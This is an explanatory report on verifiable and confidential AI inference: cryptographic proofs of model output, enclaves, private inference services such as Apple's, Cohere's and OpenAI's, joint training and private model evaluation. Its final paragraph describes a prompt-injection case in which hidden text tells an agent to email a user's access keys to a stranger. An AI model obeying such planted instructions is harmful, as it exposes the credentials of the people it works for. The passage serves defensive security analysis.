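The systems prove different things on different hardware, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. The figures for zkLLM and Attestable are from Xia and colleagues, who took those for Attestable from the company's blog.

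Anthropic and several academic partners released FlashProve in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists two threats that FlashProve should expose: a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with the answer before it reaches the user. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The team verified the protocol with a proof assistant but does not guarantee that the running code matches it.

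FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the most likely next one after a window of 1,024 tokens (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*), which is much less than a whole discharge letter. An optional policy checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. It does not check random sampling, and it accepts a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one. A patient record of 3,000 tokens would not fit in the 1,024-token window. FlashProve also achieves its speed by proving 24 requests together, so a batch takes nearly four minutes.

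Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stops. It proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents, and 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on Solberg's serving software, which takes about 2.7 times as long as a standard 8-bit server to read a prompt. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and a checker could reconstruct the weights after about 20,000 of them. For now, the system suits auditors of models whose weights are already public.

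Both systems prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, so the proof applies to a provider's responses only if the provider serves that version. The conversion reduces accuracy somewhat. For Qwen2.5-32B, the most likely token was the same in Sable's version and the original at 86.3% of positions, though Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A hospital would have to test the converted model on its own letters before relying on it.

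None of these proofs hides the patient's record from the provider. The zero-knowledge property hides the model's weights from the customer, but the provider needs the plaintext prompt to run the model and to prove that it did. A provider could return a valid proof and still sell a copy of the record. The hospital could therefore use proofs instead of attestation as evidence of integrity, but it would still need an enclave for confidentiality.

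### Checking a sample instead

Providers can reduce the computation needed for proofs by proving only part of the work, as long as they can't predict which part. They commit to all the intermediate results before a random process chooses the pieces to check. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks find at least one wrong piece with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. If a tenth of the work is wrong, 44 checks have a 99% chance of finding an error.

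A provider that derives the random choices by hashing its own commitment can keep changing the commitment until the choices miss the bad pieces. Song's design keeps the chance of success below one in 2⁴⁰ even after 2⁶⁴ such attempts, by limiting each attempt's chance to 2^−105. This takes 105 checks if half the work is wrong, and 691 if only a tenth is. The design checks three separate pools, so the totals are 315 and 2,073.

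This design lets the provider keep its normal floating-point software, because each sampled step is checked only to within a rounding tolerance. But at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. The design is also still slow. A version with 153 samples took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, longer than Sable needs for 4,096 tokens on a model fifty times larger.

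Other groups are working on the same idea. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested proofs of randomly chosen layers on models from GPT-2 up to a 70-billion-parameter Llama, though the 70-billion-parameter result comes from one run. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) replace full proofs with a lighter sampling protocol. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor poses as an ordinary user and sends random queries. The provider has already committed to the scores behind each choice of word, and must then prove a statistical summary that would differ if the provider had swapped the model.

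The auditor can also run the model again, but floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Different GPUs add in different orders, and one tiny difference can change a word and then every word after it. EigenAI avoids this by fixing the exact hardware and software. *TOPLOC* instead records a fingerprint of the model's internal values that tolerates small differences. The fingerprint is 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 2.6 kilobytes for a 300-token letter. In the researchers' tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. The check is much faster than the original run because the auditor already has the whole answer and can process its tokens in parallel.

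Repeating the run requires the weights and the plaintext prompt, so a hospital that asked an outside auditor to repeat it would be sharing the patient's record with another company. To avoid this, the hospital could run the check inside a second enclave, or occasionally send the provider records of invented patients and have the auditor repeat only those runs.

### A small enclave that checks a large GPU

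The provider may have an ordinary GPU without a confidential mode. A processor enclave can then give it the heavy work and check the results. The standard trick for matrix products is Freivalds' algorithm. To check a GPU's claim that A × B = C, the enclave picks a secret random vector w and compares A(Bw) with Cw. For example:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
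- The GPU returns C with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).
- With w = (2, 3), Bw is (28, 38) and A(Bw) is (104, 236). Cw is also (104, 236), so the enclave accepts.
- If the GPU had returned 51 instead of 50, Cw would be (104, 239), and the enclave would reject it.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes 69 billion multiplications and the check takes 50 million. The GPU has no access to w, so it can't produce an error designed to cancel out.

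Language models complicate this because their attention step, which relates each token to the earlier ones, also needs huge numbers of exponentials. Older schemes computed these inside the enclave, which meant repeatedly moving data between the enclave and the GPU. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriAttn, which leaves the exponentials on the GPU too and checks them using the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The enclave raises the returned values to secret whole-number powers, multiplies them together and takes the logarithm, which should equal the sum of the inputs weighted by those powers. The enclave therefore computes one logarithm instead of a whole row of exponentials. Both checks allow a small tolerance for rounding, so an error below that size would pass.

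On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 6,000-token prompts, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the older scheme. It was roughly a hundred times as fast as zkLLM. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with an unchecked GPU, so the results don't show how much speed a provider would give up. VeriAttn protects only integrity. The GPU works on plaintext outside the enclave, where the host can read it, so VeriAttn suits a customer who is more worried about wrong answers than leaks.

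### Choosing what to keep

| Kind of record | What it shows | Who can check it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release log | The enclave's program is on public record | Anyone | 640 bytes per check in a log of a million entries, plus the reviewers' time |
| Signed receipt | What the signer recorded about one request | Anyone with the public key, once the hospital reveals the contents | A signature and a few hashes |
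| Full proof (FlashProve, Sable) | A committed model gave this output, within the limits of each system | Anyone with the proof and the commitment | 41 to 94 times the original computation |
| Sampled proof (Song) | The provider did more than a set share of the work correctly | Anyone with the proof and the commitment | 450 seconds of GPU time for a very small model |
| Recomputation (EigenAI, TOPLOC) | A second run gives the same or nearly the same result | Someone with the weights and the plaintext prompt | At most one more run per request checked |
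| Enclave-checked GPU (VeriAttn) | The GPU's results are correct within a tolerance | Anyone who accepts the enclave's attestation | Less than older enclave schemes; no comparison with an unchecked GPU |

Logs and receipts are cheap enough to keep for every request, but full proofs are not. A hospital that uses an open-weight model could ask for proofs of only a few requests. If it writes 500 letters a day, proving them all with Sable would cost about $32 a day, at 6.4 cents each. Proving five, chosen at random after the letters arrive, would cost 32 cents. If the provider used a cheaper model for one letter in ten, the hospital would have a 99% chance of catching it within nine days.

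## How private inference services handle a request

A private inference service is designed to run a model on a user's prompt without letting the provider read the prompt or the answer. Apple, Google and Meta were all running such services for consumers by the end of 2025, and AI companies began offering them to businesses in 2026. Besides enclaves, attestation and public logs, these services need a way to carry an encrypted request through the provider's own network without decrypting it. Some also hide who sent the request.

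### A doctor's request to Apple

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the model on a phone or laptop. It serves Apple's own AI features, and other companies can't run it because it needs Apple's servers. So suppose that the doctor drafts the discharge letter with the writing tools on an iPad, and that the iPad passes the job to the cloud. The request goes through these steps:

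1. The iPad obtains a list of available servers, which Apple calls nodes, with an attestation and a public key for each.
2. It checks each node's certificate chain and looks for the node's measurement in Apple's transparency log. It drops any node that fails.
3. It encrypts the patient's record with a fresh key, then encrypts that key separately for each remaining node.
4. It attaches a single-use token, which shows that the request comes from an eligible device but not from which one.
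5. It sends the request to a relay that another company runs. The relay forwards it to Apple without the iPad's network address.
6. Apple's gateway checks the token, and a load balancer passes the request to one of the chosen nodes. Neither has a key that opens it.
7. The node decrypts the record in memory, runs the model and encrypts the letter for the iPad.
8. After replying, the node deletes the record and the letter. It also generates new disk encryption keys at every restart and never saves the old ones, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

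The nodes use Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system based on the iPhone's. It has no remote login, and only a fixed set of reviewed log messages can leave the node.

Apple published five requirements along with the design:

| Requirement | What it means for the patient's record |
|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The node uses the record only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards |
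| Enforceable guarantees | The protection comes from technical limits, and does not depend on outside parts such as the load balancer |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff have no way around the protection, even to fix an outage |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the whole system |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can check that the software in use is the software Apple published |

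### Hiding who sent the request

The relay follows a standard called Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), which divides information about a request between two organisations. The relay sees the iPad's network address but can't read the encrypted request. Apple receives the request from the relay, along with thousands of others, without the iPad's address. If the two companies pooled their records, they could match requests to senders by time and size.

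A login would identify the user, so Apple instead uses tokens with blind signatures, which let it sign a token without seeing it. In a toy example with small numbers, Apple's public key is the pair (33, 3), its private exponent is 7, and every result is the remainder after dividing by 33.

1. The iPad picks a token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to Apple.
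2. Apple knows at this point whose iPad it is and confirms that it is eligible. It signs by computing 7⁷, which leaves 28.
3. The iPad divides by its blinding number and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5.
4. Later, the iPad sends 5 and 14 with its request. The gateway computes 14³, which leaves 5, so the signature is good.

Apple saw 7 and 28 when it issued the token, and 5 and 14 when the iPad used it. It can't connect the two pairs without the blinding number.

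A service that can't tell who owns an anonymous token also has trouble noticing when a thief is using it. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that surveys these services and proposes an open alternative, cites researchers who carried out token theft against Apple Intelligence, the product that Private Cloud Compute serves.

The relay hides the iPad's address mainly to stop attackers from targeting particular users. The record itself contains the patient's name, but that is readable only inside the node. Suppose an attacker has secretly taken over one node out of 1,000, and each request is encrypted for ten nodes picked at random. The attacker's node can then open about 1% of all requests, but the attacker can't choose which ones. If the load balancer could recognise the hospital's requests, an attacker who also controlled the load balancer could include the compromised node among the ten for every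 one of them.

### What researchers can inspect

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of adding it to the log. Researchers can run the node software in a virtual machine on an ordinary Mac and send it test requests. Apple has also released the source code of some security components and offers up to $1 million to anyone who can remotely run code of their choice with full privileges on a node.

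This is more than most providers offer, but outsiders may have to wait up to three months for a release's image, even though a device can accept the release as soon as it is in the log. The build process and much of the surrounding code are also not public, so *OpenPcc* concludes that a third party can confirm what is running but can't rebuild it.

*OpenPcc* makes the more basic objection that Apple makes the chips, certifies them and runs the service, so the customer relies on one company for everything, as with Google's TPUs. That is a fair description, but to abuse that trust Apple would have to deceive both its customers and the researchers who examine its software images.

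### Google and Meta

Google's Private AI Compute resembles Apple's service from the user's side, with an encrypted connection into an enclave, a relay and no retention after the request. *OpenPcc* describes the hardware as AMD processors with SEV-SNP plus Google's TPUs, for which Google supplies the attestation. Google has published a technical brief but, according to the paper, neither source code nor a binary that outsiders can examine. (The paper's comparison table credits Google with keeping the operator separate from the root of trust, while its text gives Google as an example of the opposite. The text seems right, at least for the TPUs.)

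Most outside evidence on Google's service comes from NCC Group, a security company that reviewed it for Google in 2025. NCC Group found that timing differences in the relay could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users obscures these differences.

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp could summarise messages without Meta being able to read them. It uses confidential virtual machines and Nvidia GPUs rather than chips Meta designed, so AMD and Nvidia vouch for the hardware and Meta runs the service. The phone gets an anonymous token, connects through another company's relay and checks the enclave's attestation against a log outside Meta's control. In principle, this separates the roles better than Apple's design does, but Trail of Bits and Sardar's team both found serious flaws in Private Processing.

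The article *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes real benefits of all three services, but notes that their users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, the network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. End-to-end encryption between two people requires trusting fewer parties.

### Anthropic's design starts with the weights

In June 2025, Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs published a design that focuses more on protecting the model. Anthropic's companion post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, describes the design as a sketch of early research, so the design is not a service that a hospital could buy.

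Most inference software changes often, and checking every change would be slow. Anthropic therefore leaves most of it outside the protected area and puts a small program, the loader, in a separate virtual machine. The loader decrypts data, passes it to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. To the rest of the system, it looks like an accelerator. It runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server. The signature shows that several engineers have reviewed the program. A key server checks the loader's attestation before giving it any decryption keys.

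The placement of that key server matters a great deal for the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) compares three options:

- **The cloud company's key service.** This is the most convenient, but someone who breaks into the model owner's cloud administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without touching an enclave.
- **A key server on the model owner's own machine.** The policy is then out of the intruder's reach. The owner has to secure the machine and write code that checks attestations correctly, which the report warns is easy to get wrong.
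- **A key server inside the enclave.** The key never leaves protected memory. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key may exist only as long as the enclave keeps running.

The report cites a RAND study that in effect requires the last option for models with dangerous capabilities. Owners of such models could also keep the key server offline except when a machine has to load the weights.

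The patient's record would arrive encrypted at Anthropic's API server, which would decrypt it, turn it into tokens and encrypt it again for the loader. Anthropic wants hardware-based controls wherever customer data is decrypted and calls the API server's security equally important, but its post doesn't cover that security, so the hospital would have no description of the first machine to decrypt the record. When it wrote the post, Anthropic also expected to rely on its cloud providers for physical security and the hypervisor, because not all accelerators supported confidential computing.

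The joint report describes a stricter arrangement, in which only the enclave can decrypt the prompt. Companies that used it in 2025 had to write much of the code themselves. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype that connects a user's laptop to a protected H100. The group found no ready-made code for it.

### OpenPcc on standard hardware

OpenPcc aims to let any provider run a service like Apple's on hardware it can buy. *Introducing OpenPCC* (Mortensen, 2025) announced a separate project from the company Confident Security with almost the same name. OpenPcc's prototype runs Llama-3 8B in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one H100. A gateway passes encrypted requests to the virtual machine and stores recent attestation results, but has no keys. The hospital's software checks the attestation result itself before it encrypts the record. After each request,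 the server wipes the prompt, the keys and the KV cache (the model's stored intermediate results). Wiping the cache is necessary because other researchers have reconstructed prompts from KV caches.

A full attestation of the processor and GPU took 2.03 seconds, or 3.3 seconds from a cold start. The client's checks took 1.53 milliseconds, and encrypting the data took microseconds. Since many requests can share one attestation, the average overhead per request is 2,032 ÷ N + 1.53 milliseconds, where N is the number of requests that share it. The average is 21.9 milliseconds when 100 requests share an attestation and 3.6 milliseconds when 1,000 do.

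The attestation result expires after five minutes. A hospital that writes 500 letters over a ten-hour day would send about four in that time, so if the hospital had the server to itself, attestation would add roughly half a second per letter. On a busy shared server, the gateway would spread that time over other customers' requests too.

The researchers then compared the whole system with the same gateway and server with protection off, in 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Protection raised the median delay before the first token by 6.7%. The delay rose by 28.9% for a single 32-token prompt, where fixed overhead was a larger share of the processing time, and hardly at all for long prompts in large batches. After the first token, the median loss in generation speed was 3.8%. These losses are smaller than the 15% to 17.5% that Wang and colleagues measured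 on an H100, but their server was overloaded. The OpenPcc team tested prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, so these results don't cover a 3,000-token patient record.

Comparing the system with an unprotected model behind a gateway makes its slowdown look a little smaller. With 64 simultaneous requests of 1,024 tokens, the unprotected model generated 63 tokens per second for each user without a gateway and 26 behind the unprotected gateway. The prototype's gateway thus reduced speed far more than the enclave did. Better engineering could probably recover most of the speed lost to the gateway.

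The security of the prototype lags further behind the design. The paper's comparison table gives OpenPcc the top rating for reproducible builds and for hiding the user, but according to a later section, the team has not built the relay, the reproducible image or the transparency log. The client also accepts processors whose status is "OutOfDate", meaning that they lack security updates. In the prototype, the client checks a software measurement of only the virtual machine's firmware, although the design calls for measuring the kernel and the model server too.

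### Two services for businesses

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added an encrypted version of its Model Vault on 16 September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reported that this version costs the same as the standard one. Each customer gets dedicated servers, with Intel or AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode, and can run Cohere's models or open ones such as Gemma and Qwen.

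The hospital must reach the vault through a small proxy program on its own network, which takes ordinary requests from the hospital's other software. Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API* explains that the proxy checks the vault's attestation, encrypts the request, and sends nothing if the check fails. Cohere supplies the proxy, and the default download is always the newest version, so a hospital should follow Cohere's advice and pin the proxy to a version that somebody has reviewed.

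Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways the check can work, depending on the processor. AMD vaults use the background-check model, in which the hospital's proxy is the verifier and Nvidia's service helps check the GPU. Intel vaults use the passport model, with tokens from Intel Trust Authority that last a few minutes. The difference would matter if the hospital had to investigate a wrong dose six months later. Cohere notes that the AMD record is signed by a temporary key inside the hospital's own proxy, so a third party can't verify it afterwards. The record for an Intel vault is better evidence in a dispute because Intel signs it.

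Cohere also uses OHTTP, but its documentation doesn't describe an independent relay, and the hospital identifies itself with an account key. Hiding the sender would achieve little anyway on servers with only one customer. The routing headers are unencrypted, and an observer can see the timing and size of requests and which model they are for.

When a vault has several servers, they share their decryption keys with each other after passing attestation, so any of them can answer any request. This is simpler than Apple's method of encrypting for chosen nodes. However, one compromised server could open every request to that hospital's vault, though not those of other customers.

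According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, zero data retention applies only when it is enabled, so the hospital should check that setting as well as the attestation.

In September, Kerner reported that Cohere planned to open-source its serving software. Cohere's documentation now describes its code as open and reproducible, but Cohere's *Security Model* says that some firmware and virtual-device components from the hardware makers and the cloud platform remain closed.

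OpenAI is at an earlier stage. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman announced a test with a small group of business customers on 25 November. The service is in alpha, and OpenAI has given no date for general release. *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that there is no public price yet. OpenAI pairs the service with Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse without letting staff read the content.

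In its product description, OpenAI promises "attested confidential environments" that customers can verify. The launch coverage doesn't specify the chips, the verifier, the encryption method or whether outsiders will be able to read the code. Until a hospital has those details, it can't compare the service with Cohere's, so OpenAI isn't in the table below.

| Service | Hardware | Who checks, and when | Public code | Sender hidden | Weights hidden from the host | What it keeps |
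|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's chips | User's device, for every node it encrypts to | Software images and some source | Yes | Apple is owner and host | Nothing after the reply |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors, Google's TPUs | User's device, on connecting | No | Yes | Google is owner and host | Nothing after the request |
| Meta Private Processing | Confidential virtual machines, Nvidia GPUs | User's phone, on connecting | Software hashes in an outside log | Yes | Meta is owner and host | Nothing after the session |
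| Anthropic and Pattern Labs (design only) | Several options | Key server, before it releases keys | Recommended | No | Yes, a main aim | Not specified |
| OpenPcc (prototype) | Intel TDX, one H100 | Customer's software, every five minutes | Yes, but no reproducible image | Planned | In memory | Session keys, until the attestation expires |
| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted | Intel or AMD processors, Nvidia GPUs | Customer's proxy, each session and key renewal | Yes, except some firmware | No | In memory; storage not described | Nothing, if zero data retention is on |

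### Checking at start-up or for each request

A provider can check a server once, when it starts, and refuse to use it if the check fails. This protects the provider against mistakes, but the hospital still has to take the provider's word that the record went to a server that passed. If the hospital's own software checks the server just before sending the record, the hospital no longer has to rely on the provider's word, because this check ties the record's encryption to the server that passed.

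The timing of the check also determines how quickly a client stops using a server with a newly discovered flaw. Suppose a server starts on Monday and passes, and on Tuesday Intel announces a serious flaw in its firmware. If the only check was on Monday, the server may keep receiving patient records until its next restart, perhaps weeks later. If the hospital relies on tokens that last five minutes, its software can stop sending records within five minutes of the verifier raising its minimum firmware version. With a fresh check for every request, the software would send no more records after that change. None of these checks protects the records if the client accepts outdated firmware, as OpenPcc's does.

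At OpenPcc's speed, a fresh check for each request would add about two seconds to each of the hospital's letters, or 17 minutes a day for 500 letters, spread over everyone who writes them. Most doctors could accept that delay for a letter that takes minutes to review. In a conversation, two extra seconds before each answer would be irritating, which is presumably why Cohere and OpenPcc check once and reuse the result for a short time.

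In September, Kerner found it unclear whether Cohere verifies a vault at start-up or on every request. According to Cohere's current documentation, the proxy verifies the vault before each session and again whenever the encryption key changes. With Cohere's Python software, every response also carries an attestation certificate. The certificate arrives after the record has left the hospital, so it can't prevent a leak, but it shows which software produced a particular letter. The badge in Cohere's web dashboard doesn't show this. Cohere describes it as a status display that isn't tied to the customer's actual connection.

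### When a reseller sits in between

Many customers reach a model through a reseller or gateway, and whether their prompts stay private from it depends on who encrypts them. If the reseller runs the software that checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt, it can read the whole prompt even when every check succeeds. Cohere offers a hosted version of its proxy that works this way, but it is off by default and only for demonstrations, because the customer has to trust Cohere with the plaintext.

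If the hospital encrypts the record itself, the reseller handles only ciphertext. The reseller still knows which customer is sending a request, when, and roughly how much text is involved, and it can delay or drop requests. It can also change anything sent outside the encryption. Miller describes how, at Venice, the key for encrypting the answer travelled in an unprotected header that Venice's server rewrote on every request. An insider there could have substituted their own key and read the answers.

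In OpenPcc, the client's public key is also sent unencrypted, but changing it would not help an attacker. The server combines that key with its own private key to derive the key that decrypts the request. If an attacker substituted a different public key, the server would derive the wrong decryption key, fail to decrypt the request, and send no answer.

End-to-end encryption also prevents a gateway from doing much of its usual work. Only the enclaves that the hospital chose can decrypt a request, so the gateway can't search prompts for passwords, store answers for reuse, or switch a request to a cheaper provider when the usual one is busy. To keep a second provider in reserve, the hospital has to approve that provider's measurements in advance and encrypt the record again when it switches.

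## Training, evaluation and agents that use several parties' data

Training and evaluation often need data from several organisations that don't want to show it to each other. The usual solution extends key release, in which an owner hands over a decryption key only after checking an enclave's attestation. The owners agree on one program, and each encrypts its input with its own key. Each owner releases its key only to an enclave whose attestation identifies that program. The program needs every key, so any owner can stop it from running by withholding its own.

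### Two hospitals train one model

Suppose hospitals A and B want a model that drafts discharge letters the way their doctors write them, but neither has enough letters of its own. They decide to fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples.

Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview* divides such a project into three roles. Data collaborators own the inputs, a workload author writes the program, and a workload operator runs it. Here the hospitals are the collaborators. The author could be a software company and the operator a university computing department, and neither would have access to the letters. The project would go roughly like this:

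1. The software company writes the training program. Staff at both hospitals review it.
2. Each hospital supplies invented records, and the operator tests the program on them in a debug version of the enclave, where mistakes are easy to see.
3. Both hospitals approve the final version and record its hash. Each uploads its real letters in encrypted form and keeps the key in its own key broker.
4. The operator starts the program in a production enclave. Each hospital's broker checks the attestation and releases its key. The brokers have to refuse the debug version.
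5. The program decrypts both sets of letters, trains the model and encrypts the result for the agreed recipients.

The approved configuration should include the recipients' public keys. Otherwise the operator could supply its own key at start-up and receive the model from a run that passed every check.

The hospitals also have to decide whether to keep their own copies of the model's weights. If they do, each can run the model on its own machines, but each can also spend unlimited time trying to extract the other's records from it. If the model stays in an enclave and the hospitals only send it requests, they can restrict what it returns, but they depend on the enclave for as long as they use the model. In either case, as Allen and colleagues point out, the enclave can attach an attestation of who contributed data and how the model was trained.

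If the base model is proprietary, its owner becomes a third key holder and also checks the enclave, as in Red Hat's design (*Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, 2025). Standards for recording the owner's conditions are still immature. The public demonstration of one, the Weight Custody Manifest, used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips (Pogorelec, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026).

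The hospitals could avoid pooling their letters by using federated learning. Each hospital trains the model on its own letters and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a coordinator, which combines them. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026) recommends secure aggregation, which reveals only the combined change. With only two hospitals this achieves little, because hospital A can subtract its own change from the total to get hospital B's. An enclave avoids that problem and the extra complexity, though the finished model can still leak information from the letters.

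Commercial services for this kind of work exist, but not all are ready for patients' records. In Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms*, everyone whose dataset a query uses must approve the query. In mid-2026 the analytics version was still a limited preview, and Microsoft told customers not to use it for personal data. Microsoft reports that Scotiabank, working with a partner company, used other Microsoft confidential computing tools to look for signs of human trafficking in money flows between banks.

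### Private tests for private models

An AI developer doesn't want to give its weights to an outside tester, and the tester doesn't want the developer to see the test questions, because the developer could then train the model on them. An enclave can run the model on the questions while keeping the weights hidden from the tester and the questions hidden from the developer.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot run by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The pilot used an AMD confidential environment with an Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud. Each organisation kept its private asset on its own server, next to a mock version with the same structure but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions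 and submitted it with rules for its inputs, outputs and execution. Both sides reviewed and signed the code. Their servers then sent the private assets to the enclave, which returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's private model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's private test. It therefore tested the procedure and provides almost no evidence about running large models.

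The procedure worked and took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96% agreeing on what to run. That share might not grow much with a larger model, since reviewers read the code and not the weights, but they would presumably read more slowly if real weights were at stake. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a browser. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a developer of a proprietary model would probably not accept.

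A later pilot used a real proprietary model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes work with Google and the auditing organisation AVERI that used unpublished prompts from the industry benchmarking group MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute. According to Google DeepMind (2026), evaluators previously relied on contracts and no-logging arrangements to keep their prompts confidential.

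*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a way for a model's users to check an audit's result. The developer can first have an enclave compress the model and attest that the compressed version came from the original. The developer and the auditor then each send encrypted inputs to a new enclave, which runs the test and publishes an overall score in a transparency log, with hashes of the model and the test. When a user later sends a prompt, the enclave that answers it attests that it is running the model with that score. A hospital could use this to confirm that the model writing its letters is the one that passed a medical safety test.

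The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, in an AWS Nitro Enclave without a GPU. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The accuracy figures below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
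| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave reduced speed by only 10% on the same number of cores, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine, part of which stays outside the enclave. Running without a GPU raised the cost far more. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for an unprotected CPU. At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a protected GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times, and it could be much lower, judging by the slowdowns that other researchers have since measured on such GPUs.

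Compression is a more awkward problem. The full model scored 7.5 percentage points higher than the compressed one in the enclave, so a compressed model's score is only a rough guide to the full model's. A GPU enclave that can hold the full model would fix this.

The developer and auditor could also repeat the audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that producing a false score would require breaking more than one. But each extra enclave receives the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

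### Where plaintext leaves the pipeline

A hospital's AI system usually does more than run a model. It may also search an archive, train on old letters, store earlier conversations and call outside tools. Each of these can expose plaintext even if the model is well protected.

Schambach and colleagues designed ENCLAVEX to cover training and fine-tuning as well as inference, but they timed only inference and attestation. On an H200, confidential mode increased the time to the first token by 38% for the shortest prompts they tested (32 tokens) and 11% for the longest (1,024). ENCLAVEX's extra check of the application took about 15 milliseconds. The attestation was incomplete. They skipped the processor check because Intel's library could not verify their pre-production processor, and they installed the application's signing key by hand.

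**Document retrieval.** Before a model can answer from an archive, a search program has to find the relevant documents. If that program runs outside the enclave, its operator can read the question and the documents. Encrypting the documents and searching inside the enclave prevents this, but the host may still see which ones the enclave fetches. If a request fetches only the HIV clinic's files, for example, the host can infer that the question is probably about HIV.

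Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, measured this leak by testing how often an observer who guessed among the fetched records picked a relevant one. The observer succeeded 63% of the time with ordinary retrieval, but only 5% of the time when the model instead read every record in a fixed order and made notes on each. Reading one record took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds, so a search would take 6 to 11 minutes for a patient's 200 documents and more than two days for 100,000 documents. Several users can share one pass through the archive, but for now the method suits only small collections.

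**Fine-tuning.** Some designs train outside the enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes training today's large models inside one as impractical. Its system, AFTUNE, trains at full speed on ordinary accelerators, records cryptographic commitments during training, and later recomputes sampled steps in a processor enclave. This gives the hospital evidence that the provider trained the model correctly, but the letters are in plaintext on the accelerators. Fine-tuning a smaller model entirely inside an enclave looks feasible, given the 10% to 13% training slowdown that Asad and Grunseid measured on eight protected GPUs. The enclave must still encrypt the model copies and logs that training programs regularly write to disk.

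**Conversation state.** An assistant that remembers a patient from one week to the next has to store its notes somewhere while the enclave is off. The enclave should encrypt the notes before they leave, using a key that a later enclave can obtain after attestation. Encryption alone would not stop the host from returning last week's notes instead of the current ones. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that numbers each stored entry with a protected counter so that it can reject an old copy.

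**Agents and outside tools.** An agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching a drug database or booking an appointment. Its requests are encrypted on the network, but the tool's operator has to decrypt them. The booking service's operator will see the patient's name unless the service also runs in an attested enclave. If it does, the agent should check the enclave's attestation before sending the name.

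Agents also need passwords or access keys for these tools. Key release can deliver a password safely to the enclave, but the agent inside may then reveal it. In one attack that Bodea and colleagues consider, a user asks an agent to display some access keys, and hidden text includes an instruction to email them to a stranger as well. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this because the agent has permission to read the keys.

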